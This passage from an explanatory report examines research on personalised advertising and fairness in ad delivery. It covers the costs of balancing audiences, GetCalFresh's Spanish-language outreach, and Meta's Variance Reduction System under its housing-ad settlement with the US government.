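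That could be good for people who hate ads. But time on Facebook is a poor measure of harm, because someone who keeps clicking on bad ads without leaving looks tolerant of them. The predictions for individuals are also rough, since they come from an experiment with only 827 people in the two relevant groups. Because the researchers recruited participants through Facebook ads, people who block or ignore ads were missing or under-represented.

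### People who refuse $100

An experiment with ad blockers provides the clearest evidence that people differ widely. In *The Welfare Effects of Ad-Blocking*, Lin, Cheyre and Acquisti (2023) had some people remove their ad blockers and had others, who didn't use one, install one. Those who removed their blockers had a worse time online and were less satisfied with recent purchases. Those who installed one reported fewer regrets about purchases and felt better in general.

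The researchers also measured how much money people wanted to switch. Some refused to remove their ad blocker even for more than $100, while a similar number refused large payments to install one. Most people would switch for a moderate sum. In an average, these strong opposing preferences could cancel out, making it look as if hardly anybody cares.

People may refuse to install an ad blocker because they distrust unfamiliar software or worry that it will break websites, so refusing doesn't necessarily mean they love ads. But Lin and colleagues show that a small average effect, like the one on Facebook, wouldn't justify treating everyone as indifferent to ads. About 40% of internet users have an ad blocker, according to *The Welfare Effects of Advertising Exposure*, a later presentation by the same researchers.

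### The sellers and prices behind the ads

Another way to judge an ad is to compare its product with what the same person could have found by searching. In *Behavioral advertising and consumer welfare*, Schnadower Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti (2022) asked 487 Americans to visit websites that commonly show personalised ads and copy the links from the ads they saw. Research assistants then used Google to find a competing product for each of the 1,169 advertised products. Participants later rated the advertised products, the competing ones and random products from other participants' ads.

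The competing products were 10% cheaper on average than the advertised products, but only 53% of them cost less. The average hides the other 47% of cases, in which the advertised product cost the same or less.

Some of the competing products may have been cheaper because they were worse. About half of the advertised products were also sold by other sellers, so prices could be compared for the same product. The advertised price was 7.75% below the average price on the first page of search results, but 7.9% above the lowest. The paper's summary says that ads came with higher prices for identical products, which is true only for shoppers who find the cheapest offer.

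Ads also led to worse sellers on average. The advertised sellers averaged 3.41 out of 5 on a review site, compared with 3.53 for sellers found through search, and more of them had an F, the lowest grade from the Better Business Bureau, an American organisation that rates businesses. But individual sellers' ratings typically differed by about one star, far more than the gap between the two averages, so many ads probably led to good shops.

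A second study a year later, with about 490 people, gave similar results. It also helped explain why participants found advertised products more relevant than random ones. Schnadower Mustri and colleagues (2024) report that this advantage disappeared once they accounted for what participants had already searched for. The ads seem mostly to have reminded people of things they were already looking for. In a 2023 version of the paper, the researchers estimate that products found through search were slightly better for consumers overall than advertised ones, after accounting for seller quality, and that random products were the worst.

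The 20 most common websites supplied 50% of the search results but only 35% of the ads, so ads gave smaller sellers more of a chance. This may have helped people with unusual needs, but Schnadower Mustri and colleagues didn't test whether it did. Each participant rated all three kinds of product, so the researchers could have counted how many people preferred the advertised one, but they report these ratings as averages. The results may also not apply to social networks, which have more data about their users than the websites in the study do.

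### Experiments in progress

New experiments should give better evidence about personalisation. Acquisti, Cheyre and Firullo (2026), in *Advertising and the Cost of Search*, describe one in which 1,200 Americans browse normally for three months with no display ads, ads based only on the page they are viewing, or ordinary personalised ads. The researchers will measure how long people take to find and buy what they want, and how satisfied they are with it. They will also separate planned purchases from those that began with an ad, which matters because a quick purchase is only a clear benefit if the person already wanted the product.

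The researchers plan to compare effects by age, income, education, computer skills and concern about privacy, but say they won't treat any of these results as conclusive. Small subgroups make such comparisons unreliable. With about 400 people in each group, the experiment can reliably detect a change of 2.9 percentage points in the share of shopping sessions that end in a purchase, which is expected to be 7.1%. For a type of person who makes up a tenth of the sample, the change would have to be roughly three times as large, so ads would have to more than double the purchase rate for the experiment to reliably detect an increase.

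Another registered experiment, *Experience and the Demand for Ad Personalization*, comes closer to observing the same person under both conditions. The researchers record people's normal browsing for a week, then use a browser extension to switch their ad settings on Google, Meta and Amazon to the opposite of what they are used to. Someone who has always had personalised ads, for example, will see ads that aren't personalised. The researchers will measure how relevant and how annoying people find the ads. Part of any difference may be due to people wanting to buy different things from one week to the next.

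## What fairness costs in lost sales, and who pays

An advertiser that discovers its campaign is missing a group of people can pay to reach them. If they cost more to reach than its usual customers, the same budget will bring in fewer sales. The advertiser then has to maximise its total sales while keeping the difference in reach between the groups within some limit. The price of fairness is the share of sales it gives up to do so:

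price of fairness = (most sales without the limit − most sales with it) / most sales without the limit

Suppose an advertiser has $1,000, and each sale takes $5 of ads in group A and $8 in group B. If the advertiser spends everything on group A, it makes 200 sales. If it splits the money equally, it makes 100 sales in A and 62.5 in B, or 162.5 in total. The equal split loses 37.5 of the 200 sales, so the price of fairness is about 19%.

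Equal spending still leaves group B with fewer sales. To make the same number in each group, the advertiser would have to spend about $385 on A and $615 on B. It would then make 77 sales in each, and the loss in sales would rise to 23%.

### When sales in the main group get dearer

The 19% figure assumes that every sale in group A costs $5, however many the advertiser has already made. Usually sales get more expensive as the advertiser runs out of the cheapest customers. The table shows what happens if the first $500 spent on A buys sales at $5 each, but the second $500 buys them at a higher price. Sales in B cost $8 throughout.

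| Cost per sale for the second $500 in A | Sales if all the money goes to A | Sales if A and B get $500 each | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 200 | 162.5 | 19% |
| $6 | 183.3 | 162.5 | 11% |
| $7 | 171.4 | 162.5 | 5% |
| $8 | 162.5 | 162.5 | 0% |

If the second $500 spent on A bought sales at $10 each, spending everything there would bring in only 150 sales. The advertiser would then do better by splitting the money, even if it cared only about sales.

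B should be compared with the last sales in A, because those are the ones the advertiser gives up. In the $7 row, those sales cost $7 each, so B is only 14% more expensive. Comparing B with the average sale in A, which costs $5.83, would overstate the difference as 37%.

### What a platform might lose

A platform faces a similar problem when it decides which ads to show. Celis and colleagues designed an auction that earns the platform as much as possible while keeping each advertiser's audience within set limits, such as at least 40% women. They prove that, under standard assumptions about bids, the platform can do this if, for each group of users, it adds a fixed amount to each advertiser's adjusted bid and lets the highest total win.

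The warehouse job ad was worth 8 cents when shown to a woman and lost to a rival ad worth 10 cents. If the platform adds 3 cents to the job ad's score for women, the job ad wins and the platform gives up about 2 cents of value. The ad still wins first for the women most likely to respond, because its score for them needs the smallest increase. This is one reason balancing an audience can cost much less than picking viewers at random.

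Celis and colleagues tested the auction on bids for Yahoo's 1,000 most popular search terms in 2002 and 2003. The data didn't describe the people searching, so they used pairs of search terms that shared several bidders to represent pairs of groups, such as men and women. In 3,282 pairs where advertisers' ads had been unevenly spread, balancing them fully cost less than 5% of revenue.

That result is encouraging but weak evidence about job ads today. The bids are more than 20 years old, and the test assumed that advertisers wouldn't change them in response to the new rules. Companies that bid on both search terms may also have valued the two terms more similarly than fashion brands value men and women.

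A stricter kind of fairness can cost far more. *Individual Fairness in Sponsored Search Auctions* (Chawla, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2019) studies a rule that gives any two people equally suited to an ad a similar chance of seeing it. Its "fair value" is the total value of the winning bids under the rule divided by the highest total possible without it. A fair value of 0.8 means that 20% of the possible value is lost, which is a price of fairness of 20%.

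One of their examples has a separate specialist for each advertiser and one "jack of all trades" who suits them all. Suppose ten advertisers each bid $1 for their own specialist and $1 for the jack of all trades. Without the rule, the platform can show all 11 people a suitable ad, for a total of $11. But the jack of all trades can see only one ad, so the chance of seeing each advertiser's ad averages one in ten. If no specialist may have a better chance than that, the ten specialists together bring in only $1. The total falls to $2, so the price of fairness is 82%.

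Few people would want a rule that does so much damage for the sake of one person. Chawla and colleagues suggest letting users choose which kinds of ad they want a guarantee for. A forklift driver who keeps bees could ask for equal access to job ads but not to ads for hive tools. The more kinds of ad each user can choose, the lower the fair value the platform can be sure of reaching.

Even among ads of one kind, the price depends on how differently advertisers bid for similar people. Suppose bids for similar people can differ by a factor of 1.2, and their chances of seeing an ad by 5 percentage points. In the worst case, a platform that handles users one at a time can then reach a fair value of only about

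1/1.2² + 0.05 = 0.74

This figure describes the hardest possible set of bids, so it doesn't conflict with the much smaller loss on the Yahoo data.

### Levelling down

A platform can also satisfy a fairness rule without helping anyone. Suppose 100 men and 100 women are online, and a job ad is worth 10 cents to the platform each time it appears. The best rival ad is worth 4 cents when shown to a man and 25 cents when shown to a woman.

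| Rule | Men who see the job ad | Women who see it | Platform's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | $35.00 |
| Equal reach | 0 | 0 | $29.00 |
| Equal reach, with 100 showings in total | 50 | 50 | $24.50 |

With no rule, the job ad goes to all the men and none of the women. If the law requires only equal reach, the cheapest way for the platform to comply is to show the ad to nobody, which cuts its revenue by 17%. This is levelling down, which makes groups more equal by giving the better-served group less without giving the other group more.

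In *Fairness in Online Ad Delivery*, Baumann, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2024) found the same effect in a simulation with 1,000 men and 1,000 women. When rival advertisers valued women's attention much more than men's, the platform met the fairness requirement by showing the job ad to fewer men rather than to more women. When the rival ads for women were valuable enough, it showed the job ad to nobody.

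Baumann and colleagues prevented this by requiring the platform to show the ad as many times as it would have without the rule. Women then saw more job ads, and the platform bore more of the cost, with its loss in the table rising to 30%. The men still lose half their showings, so the loss doesn't fall only on the platform. The platform could also pass its share on to advertisers by raising prices, unless the rules prevent this.

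The lost revenue also depended heavily on the choice of fairness rule. In one scenario, 0.5% of women would click on the job ad, compared with 4.8% of men. Requiring the ad to reach the same share of men and women cost the platform 4% of its revenue from the auctions in which the job ad competed. Requiring equal click rates among the men and women who saw the ad cost about 0.01%.

But the cheaper rule changed very little, because the men and women who saw the ad already clicked at similar rates. The platform had picked out the few women who were likely to click, and most other women would still never see the ad. A regulator that wants more women to hear about jobs would therefore gain almost nothing by choosing the cheaper rule.

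Real costs may be lower than in the simulation, which assumed that every woman's attention cost the same. A real platform could meet a target by showing ads to women whose attention costs less because other advertisers aren't competing for it.

### How advertisers respond

Advertisers may also spend differently when the rules change. *Is Fair Advertising Good for Platforms?*, by Yuan, Aseri and Mukhopadhyay, models this mathematically, with an employer and a shop competing for ad slots. Each gets a share of the slots equal to its share of their total spending.

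This example uses the paper's formulas with invented values. There are 100 slots for women and 100 for men. The employer values every slot at $3, whoever sees it. The shop values a slot at $4 if a woman sees it and $1 if a man does.

| Rule | Job ads shown to women | Job ads shown to men | Platform's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 75 | $246 |
| Employer spends equally on both | 39 | 78 | $235 |
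| Equal spending, and platform ensures equal exposure | 55 | 55 | $273 |

Forcing the employer to spend equally on men and women widens the gap. With no rule, it spends about $73 on women and $56 on men because it faces more competition for women. Under the equal spending rule, it spends about $61 on each, so it wins even fewer ad slots for women.

Under the last rule, the platform promises to top up the employer's bids for women until the job ad reaches both groups equally. The shop then gains nothing by spending more on women than on men, so it moves some of its money to men. The platform earns more because the two advertisers now compete harder to reach men.

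In the example, the platform makes money from the fairness rule at the advertisers' expense. After paying for its ads, the employer's gain drops from $224 to $179, and the shop's from $137 to $103. Men see 20 fewer job ads, and the total falls from 118 to 109. These results contradict INFORMS, which publishes the paper's journal and wrote in *New Research Finds That an ‘Equal Treatment’ Approach to Economic Opportunity Advertising* (2026) that "everyone benefits" from this kind of rule.

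The model leaves out much of a real auction, including predictions about individuals, but it gives platforms a reason to test fairness rules before assuming the rules will lose them money.

### What it cost a shop to share out coupons

Researchers have measured few real costs, partly because outsiders can't change how a platform works. One measurement comes from Digitec Galaxus, Switzerland's largest online retailer. Researchers used its browsing records from one week in 2019 to predict which visitors would leave without buying, so that the shop could offer them a coupon.

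The ordinary model would have offered coupons to 91.5% of men and 83.7% of women. Hiding visitors' gender from the model more than halved the gap but didn't close it, because men and women browse differently. The researchers then changed some of the model's least certain predictions until the figures were almost equal, at 88.9% and 89.1%.

Giving coupons to men and women at equal rates raised the estimated cost of the model's mistakes by 8.5%, from 50.8 to 55.1 cents per visit. These mistakes include giving a coupon to someone who would have bought anyway and not giving one to someone it might have persuaded. About three-quarters of the increase came from changes in mistakes about men, who were expected to spend more if they bought something.

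The 8.5% rise in the cost of mistakes was about 4 cents a visit, not an 8.5% fall in sales. The figure is uncertain because the final sample had only 400 visits and the researchers estimated the effect of the coupons without handing any out. With perfect predictions, equal coupon rates would have cost only about 2 cents a visit, so better models could make fairness cheaper.

Advertisers who try to correct skew themselves also pay more. *Into the Unknown* describes a state agency that targeted men and women separately on Google. In its campaign for clicks, separate targeting made the audience more balanced but raised the cost per impression. According to the same paper, Meta's Variance Reduction System raises advertisers' costs significantly.

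### Food benefits in San Diego

The clearest real example is GetCalFresh, which helps Californians apply for food benefits online. The non-profit Code for America runs it and advertises it on Google. Koenecke, Giannella and colleagues studied its ads in San Diego County in *Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation* (2023). In the county, 23% of adults below the poverty line mainly speak Spanish, but with Google's default settings, only about 7% of the applications that came from the ads were from Spanish speakers.

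Koenecke and colleagues ran separate campaigns in English and Spanish and estimated how many applications GetCalFresh would get each day from its budget of about $400. They assumed results would change linearly as money moved from one campaign to the other. The third row of the table uses the same assumption to find the budget split that matches the 23% figure.

| Share of budget on Spanish ads | English-speaking applicants | Spanish-speaking applicants | Total | Spanish-speaking share |
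|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36 | 3 | 39 | 8% |
| 20% | 30 | 5 | 35 | 14% |
| 42% | 24 | 7 | 31 | 23% |
| 100% | 7 | 13 | 20 | 65% |

Matching the local population in poverty would therefore reduce applications by about 20%. GetCalFresh would gain about four Spanish-speaking applicants a day and lose about 12 English-speaking ones. That is roughly three English speakers lost for each Spanish speaker gained, although Koenecke and colleagues put the ratio at six to one.

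The price depends on how the advertiser bids. When Google tried to get as many applications as possible, each one from the Spanish campaign cost 3.8 times as much as one from the English campaign. When the advertiser set a target cost per application, it cost 1.4 times as much. The two tests ran one after the other in autumn 2020, so some of the difference between them may be due to timing.

The straight-line assumption could be wrong in either direction. If the last English-speaking applicants are the most expensive to reach, moving money away from them loses fewer applicants than the table shows. But the Spanish campaign had a budget of $115 a day in the test. If few other people search for food benefits in Spanish, it might not bring in 13 applicants when its budget rises to $400.

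With a fixed budget, the change means that some English speakers miss the ad. They are also poor, so the change shifts help from one deprived group to another. Some would probably find the service anyway, since the ads appear to people who are already searching for food benefits. A funder could avoid the loss by spending about $100 more a day, which at the same cost per application would bring the total back to 39 with 23% Spanish speakers.

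### How much efficiency would the public give up?

Koenecke and colleagues also asked 1,532 American Democrats and Republicans how GetCalFresh should spend its money. Each person chose between pairs of possible results with different numbers of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking applicants. The researchers varied how many English-speaking applicants the service would lose for each extra Spanish-speaking applicant.

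At the six-for-one rate, an estimated 27% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans most preferred the option with the most applicants, compared with 26% and 46% at three for one. Most people in both parties were therefore willing to give up some applicants to help more Spanish speakers. But halving the rate hardly changed their answers, which suggests that many people supported helping Spanish speakers on principle, without closely weighing how many applicants would be lost.

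The wording of the question mattered more. When asked whether to help one Spanish speaker or several English speakers, most people in both parties chose the larger group. At the six-for-one rate, 58% of Republicans chose the most applicants when the only other option was a 23% Spanish-speaking share.

The survey is good evidence that many Americans don't want a public service only to maximise the number of people it serves, but weaker evidence of how much they would sacrifice for fairness. People may pick middle options because they look reasonable, and few respondents stood to lose anything. They might also feel differently about a shop than about food aid. GetCalFresh has since changed its budget to bring the Spanish-speaking share roughly into line with that of the local population in poverty.

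### Sales lost through neglect

So far, we have assumed that the company knows what each group would buy. When its estimates are wrong, reaching neglected people can increase sales. If the platform underestimates the beekeeper's interest in hive tools, a better estimate helps the beekeeper, the firm and the platform, and the price of fairness is negative.

Marketing can cause such errors. In the 2020 paper *Addressing Marketing Bias in Product Recommendations*, Wan, Ni and colleagues found that who bought ModCloth clothing and Amazon electronics was linked to who appeared in the product pictures. For example, a woman who would enjoy a motorcycle accessory may ignore it if every picture shows a man. A recommender trained on past purchases may then predict that women don't want it and show it to fewer of them.

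The link doesn't prove that the pictures put customers off, because companies may choose models who resemble the people already buying. The researchers made recommendations more equally accurate for different kinds of customer, with little or no loss of overall accuracy. They tested this only on past purchases, so they don't know how many extra sales a shop would make.

Companies can also neglect people whose tastes they understand perfectly, as the economist Joel Waldfogel argues in his 2007 book *The Tyranny of the Market*. Many products have fixed costs, which a company pays once however many customers it has, so it won't make the product unless enough people want it.

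Suppose an app for learning the lute costs $50,000 to make, and the company can earn $10 from each customer. Only 4,000 people want the app, and they value it at $15 each on average. The company would earn $40,000, so it doesn't make the app, even though it would be worth $60,000 to those people. The company can't collect that much because it doesn't know how much each person would pay.

Waldfogel found a similar pattern in American radio. A city can support only a limited number of stations, and Black and white listeners tend to prefer different ones. Black listeners are better served in cities with larger Black populations, but a larger white population does little to improve their options. How well a market serves someone depends partly on how many people nearby share their tastes.

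The internet reduces this problem for products that a company can sell anywhere. If 4,000 people want the lute app in each of 20 countries, the company has 80,000 possible customers. Good ad targeting can make a niche product like this profitable by helping the company find those customers.

### When serving small groups pays for itself

A company gains from serving a small group better when

extra customers × profit per customer > fixed cost + extra cost of reaching them

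Suppose a music service makes $30 a year from each listener and can keep 1% more of its niche listeners by improving its recommendations. If it has 2,000 lute enthusiasts, an improvement for them alone brings in $600 a year, which wouldn't pay for a week of an engineer's time. If the same improvement works for all of its 2 million niche listeners, it brings in $600,000.

Companies should therefore look for methods that help many small groups at once. TALL, for example, improved recommendations for both niche and mainstream users, and a service could use it without first identifying niche groups such as lute enthusiasts.

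Better service may not be profitable when customers get most of the benefit, as in the Wayfair simulation, even if it would be worth more to them than it costs the company.

Better predictions won't help much when a group actually is more expensive to reach, as women are for many job ads. If the public wants more women to hear about these jobs, someone has to pay the extra cost.

For food benefits, subsidizing outreach to Spanish speakers seems better than requiring it. GetCalFresh already wanted to reach them, and requiring it to do so on the same budget would mean fewer applicants overall. Extra money could help Spanish speakers without taking help away from other poor people.

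The case for a rule is stronger for job and housing ads on a large commercial platform, because the platform chooses who sees the ads and can spread the cost over a vast number of auctions, which a small employer can't do. But a platform could meet a rule that only requires equal reach by showing the ads less to the group that sees them most, so the rule should also keep the total number of showings from falling. Regulators would need to watch prices too, because small employers might stop advertising if the platform charged them for the correction.

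Some lost sales do not deserve compensation. If a platform shows fewer fake investment ads to the people most likely to believe them, its revenue falls, and the usual formula counts this loss as a price of fairness. But those sales would have been frauds, and the people who would have paid are better off.

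## Meta's Variance Reduction System and budget splitting

Meta has had to meet a fairness rule for housing ads under a settlement with the US government. In March 2019, the Department of Housing and Urban Development charged Facebook with breaking the Fair Housing Act, partly through how it delivered ads. The Justice Department sued in June 2022, and a judge approved the settlement six days later. Meta denied any wrongdoing.

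The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) with Meta required the company to keep its existing limits on how housing advertisers could target people, and to stop them from using a tool that found people similar to their current customers. To change how ads were delivered, Meta also had to build the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which brings the make-up of an ad's audience closer to that of the people eligible to see it. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the law allowed.

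The agreement left the size of the correction to be decided later and would lapse at the end of 2022 unless the two sides agreed on targets. They did so in January 2023, a few days after the deadline, and the settlement's term became four years, until 27 June 2026. Meta also launched VRS for US housing ads in January 2023. Austin (2023) reports in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* that Meta had added US job and credit ads by October 2023 and was about to add housing and job ads in Canada. The settlement did not require any of these additions.

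### Measuring variance

An ad's eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. VRS compares two figures for each group:

eligible ratio = ads of any kind shown to the group's eligible members in 30 days / ads of any kind shown to the whole eligible audience in 30 days

delivery ratio = this ad's impressions shown to the group / all of this ad's impressions

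The variance is half the sum of the gaps between them:

variance = ½ × (|eligible ratio − delivery ratio| for group 1 + the same for group 2 + …)

Variance here means the share of an ad's impressions that would have to move from one group to another for the two sets of ratios to match. This differs from the statistical definition.

Suppose a landlord advertises a flat to 1,000 women and 1,000 men. In the past 30 days, the women saw an average of 300 ads each and the men 200. The eligible ratio for women is 300,000 / 500,000, or 60%, although they are only half of the people. If 45% of the landlord's 2,000 impressions go to women, the variance is

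½ × (|0.60 − 0.45| + |0.40 − 0.55|) = 0.15

so 300 impressions would have to move from men to women.

Weighting people by how many ads they see makes the target easier to reach, because there are more chances to show heavy users the ad. But it sets a lower target for any group that uses Meta's apps less.

VRS uses the gender people give in their profiles and leaves out impressions shown to people whose gender Meta doesn't know. Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes, using census statistics, and sorts people into four categories: Black, Hispanic, white and other.

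The formula does little to protect very small groups. If Hispanic users make up 8% of the eligible ratio and none of them sees the ad, the variance can still be as low as 8%. An ad with that variance would pass under the settlement's looser threshold of 10%.

VRS can also miss disparities between combinations of race and gender. Suppose Black women, Black men, white women and white men each make up a quarter of the eligible audience, and the ad goes only to Black men and white women. Each gender and each race gets half of the impressions, so both variances are zero, even though no Black woman sees the ad. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, criticises VRS for overlooking such combinations and points out that it ignores disability and national origin, which the Fair Housing Act also protects.

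### Changing the bids

Timmaraju and colleagues, who built VRS at Meta, describe how it corrects an ad while the campaign is running:

1. The system counts the ad's impressions in each group and adds random noise to the counts to protect people's privacy. It then works out which groups have had too few impressions.
2. When an eligible person reaches an ad slot, a model receives a numerical summary of that person's activity, along with the latest information about which groups are behind. It doesn't receive the person's own race or gender.
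3. The model predicts whether showing the ad to this person would reduce the variance, and VRS raises or lowers the advertiser's bid accordingly.
4. The auction goes ahead, and the system updates its counts after a set number of impressions.

In the engineers' version of the auction formula, where the bid already represents the value of one impression, the total becomes

total bid = advertiser bid × VRS multiplier + quality bid

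Suppose the flat ad has a bid worth 8 cents and a quality bid of 1 cent, for a total score of 9 cents, and the best rival ad scores 11 cents. Multiplying the 8-cent bid by 1.5 raises the flat ad's score to 13 cents, and it wins.

The model can work only if people's activity contains indirect clues about their race and gender, so VRS probably works least well for people whose activity is unusual for their group. For example, the model might treat the forklift driver as it would a man.

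In the published design, the upward multiplier moves a housing ad to the top of an auction about 40% of the time, while the downward multiplier moves it to the bottom about 85% of the time. VRS can therefore keep an ad from someone much more reliably than it can get the ad to them.

In a two-week live test, raising bids alone cut the share of ads with a gender variance above 10% by 54%, and the share with a racial variance above 10% by 30%. Both raising and lowering bids cut those shares by 76% and 54%, respectively. Lowering bids helps meet the targets by taking impressions away from the group that has had more than its share, but those impressions may not go to the other group.

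VRS uses separate models for gender and race, and it raises a bid only if both models' outputs support raising it. Suppose an ad has reached too few women and too few Black people, and an ad slot opens for a Black man. The race model's output would support raising the bid, but the gender model's would not. The version of VRS that can also lower bids appears to lower the bid in this case.

### Targets and checks

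The settlement didn't require every ad to be balanced. It set targets for coverage, the percentage of housing ads whose variance is below a threshold. Imana and colleagues list the final targets:

| Variance | Ads with at least 300 impressions | Ads with at least 1,000 impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, 10% or less | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Gender, 5% or less | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, 10% or less | 80.1% | 81.0% |
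| Estimated race, 5% or less | 56.8% | 61.0% |

Every four months, Meta had to report its coverage to the government and to an outside reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse. In one report, Guidehouse recalculated the coverage and found no difference from Meta's figures. This is good evidence that Meta did the arithmetic correctly, but weaker evidence that the ads reached the people Meta counted, because Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta supplied. Guidehouse ran no test ads and received no information on costs.

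### After June 2026

The Justice Department said in January 2023 that court oversight of Meta would last through 27 June 2026. There seems to be no public notice of an extension. When the term ended, the court lost its power to enforce the agreement, and Meta was no longer required to run VRS, meet the targets or report on them.

Meta doesn't seem to have said whether it still uses VRS. Its description of the system was still online in August 2026, but an old web page is weak evidence that the system is running. The latest reviewer's report on the Justice Department's web page about the case dates from October 2024, with an update that December, so the page doesn't show whether Meta met its targets in the last part of the term.

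There is better evidence that the targeting limits have continued. Two days before the term ended, Meta's instructions for developers still opened housing, job and financial ads to all genders and, except for some European credit ads, to all adult ages. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' policies, recorded edits to only two of the 39 sentences on Meta's rules page for these ads between 28 June and 1 August. *Introducing Graph API v26.0 and Marketing API v26.0* (Farah and Jain, 2026) still treats housing, job and financial ads as special categories, and explains that Meta's automatic audience tool is on for advertisers in these categories who accept the standard settings. That leaves more of the choice of audience to Meta, so correcting delivery matters as much as before.

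Meta still has a legal reason to keep VRS. The government permanently gave up its claims about Meta's conduct up to June 2022, but its promise not to bring similar cases lasted only as long as the agreement. The Fair Housing Act still applies, so Meta could face a new lawsuit if its housing ads became skewed again.

### An independent test

Imana and colleagues tested VRS from the outside by running each ad twice, once with VRS and once without. They switched it on by labelling the ad as a housing ad. Leaving the label off a real housing ad would have broken Meta's rules, so they used six ads for other things: a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. They expected several to reach a skewed audience without VRS.

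Each ad ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget and averaged about 1,500 impressions. The audiences came from North Carolina's voter records, with equal numbers of Black and white people and of men and women. The team repeated each test on three audiences, for race and for gender, which made 36 pairs of ads.

In all 18 race tests, the variance was above 10% without VRS and below 10% with it. In 15 of them, VRS brought it below 5%. The gender tests were less informative because 15 of the 18 ads had a variance below 5% even without VRS.

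These results may be circular. Outsiders can't see Meta's eligible ratios, so the researchers estimated them by averaging the delivery ratios of the ads that ran with VRS, which meant those ads were bound to look fairly close to the target. But a separate check supports the estimate. Meta had found accounts for more of the white voters than the Black ones, and the matched audience was about 43% Black, almost the same as the 42% the researchers had estimated. VRS seems to have reduced racial skew substantially.

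The correction gave advertisers less for their money. With VRS, the ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%. The two figures measure much the same loss, because the budget didn't change.

Some of this was levelling down. In four of the six tests of the hair product ad, fewer people in both of the groups compared saw the ad when VRS was on. This may be because VRS makes the ad compete for people who cost more to reach, and the extra cost comes out of the advertiser's budget.

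Meta could share that cost. If VRS makes an 8-cent ad win a slot that the runner-up would pay 10 cents for, Meta could charge the advertiser 8 cents and cover the other 2. Imana and colleagues suggest changing how VRS affects prices, or requiring that an ad get at least as many impressions with VRS as it would without it.

### Job and credit ads

Meta's extension of VRS to job and credit ads seems to have achieved much less. The researchers ran the hair product ad again on three audiences, labelled this time as a job ad or a credit ad:

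| Label on the ad | Black share of impressions |
|---|---|
| None | 60–65% |
| Housing | 43–44% |
| Job or credit | 55–60% |

With the job or credit label, the variance stayed above 10%, close to its level without VRS. The settlement set no targets for these ads, and Meta hasn't published any of its own. The test covered one product unrelated to jobs or credit, so it can't show how well VRS corrects real job ads. But it is a strong reason not to assume that the good results for housing apply to them.

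The main experiment has similar limits. The researchers chose several ads because they expected skew, and such ads probably cost more to correct than an ordinary housing ad. They also showed the two versions of each ad to different people to keep the versions from competing, so rival bids may have differed. The tests covered only Black and white voters in one state and lasted a day each. A campaign that runs for weeks gives VRS more time to correct early imbalances, and its costs could differ.

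### What the settlement allowed

Meta could have complied fully with the settlement and still left people without useful ads, because the targets were based on impressions (how many times an ad is shown) rather than reach (how many people see it). Suppose the eligible ratio is 50% for each gender, and an ad for a flat is shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. The variance is zero, although 100 men and only one woman have seen the ad. Counting the people in each group who see an ad at least once would reveal this difference.

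The coverage targets also count every ad equally, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million. Among ads with at least 1,000 impressions, the 81% target for race allowed Meta to leave any 19% above the 10% threshold.

To see how much this could matter, Imana and colleagues examined a sample of almost 33,000 political ads from 2024, which had 1.3 billion impressions in total. A random 19% of the ads accounted for 19% of the impressions, but the largest 19% accounted for 79%. A platform could therefore exempt the largest 19% of ads and still meet the target while correcting only about a fifth of impressions. At the stricter 5% threshold, exempting the largest 39% of ads would leave out 90% of impressions.

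Nobody has shown that Meta exempted its largest campaigns, and housing ads may vary less in size than political ads. But the reviewer's reports gave only the percentage of ads that passed, so such an exemption wouldn't have shown up in them. Separate targets for small and large advertisers would fix the problem, and Meta already uses these categories internally.

### A separate budget for each group

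Budget splitting is a simpler way to correct skew. The advertiser runs a separate campaign for each group, each with its own budget. The platform can still look for the people within a group who are cheapest to reach or most likely to respond, but it can't move money from one group to another.

Equal budgets don't guarantee equal impressions, because one group may cost more to reach. Prices also change, so the advertiser has to keep adjusting the split.

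Imana and colleagues compared budget splitting with VRS 36 times, using the same six ads. Each time, they ran one $20 ad with VRS and four $5 campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In the great majority of comparisons, splitting reached more people in every group, at a lower cost per person. At least part of the higher cost under VRS therefore comes from Meta's design and could be avoided while still balancing the audience.

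Splitting the budget also accounts for combined groups, since Black women, for example, have their own budget. But the number of campaigns grows quickly. Two genders and four racial categories make eight campaigns, and dividing each by three age bands makes 24. A $20 budget would then leave less than a dollar for each.

Most housing and job advertisers in the United States couldn't split their budgets this way, because Meta doesn't let them target by gender and they rarely know their audience's race. The researchers could only because they uploaded voter lists. Meta could split the budget for advertisers using the race estimates it made for VRS. It already has tools that divide budgets automatically for other purposes.

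### People Google can't label

Real advertisers face another problem, which is that a platform may not know which group somebody belongs to. Google labels users for advertisers as male, female or unknown. Many people who search without logging in are labeled unknown, and unknown users are more likely than others to be poor or non-binary. If an advertiser splits its budget between men and women, none of it is spent on unknown users.

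*Into the Unknown*, by Isabel Corpus and Allison Koenecke, who also worked on the San Diego food benefits study, describes a campaign that faced this problem. A US state agency used Google Search ads to promote a website with advice and grants for small businesses. Women own only 39% of American businesses, and the agency didn't want to widen the gap. It wanted men and women to see the ads equally often, but as a public body it also wanted to reach people whose gender Google didn't know.

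The agency had two Google campaigns. One was set to get as many clicks as possible, and the other to get as many conversions as possible, which here meant a second click on a useful link. Over 31 weeks in 2024, men received 55.0% of the impressions in the clicks campaign, excluding unknown users. Men who saw the ad were more likely than women to click on it, which may be why Google favoured them. In the conversions campaign, men received 48.6% of the impressions.

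Google doesn't let advertisers target unknown users alone, but it does let them add unknown users to a campaign for men or women. For six weeks in early 2025, the agency therefore alternated between two arrangements:

- one campaign for women, and another for men and unknown users
- one campaign for men, and another for women and unknown users

The table shows men's share of the impressions that went to people with a known gender. The 99% margins of error are in brackets.

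| Targeting | Campaign for clicks | Campaign for conversions |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, before the split | 0.550 (0.548–0.554) | 0.486 (0.480–0.491) |
| One gender only | 0.522 (0.510–0.534) | 0.526 (0.508–0.543) |
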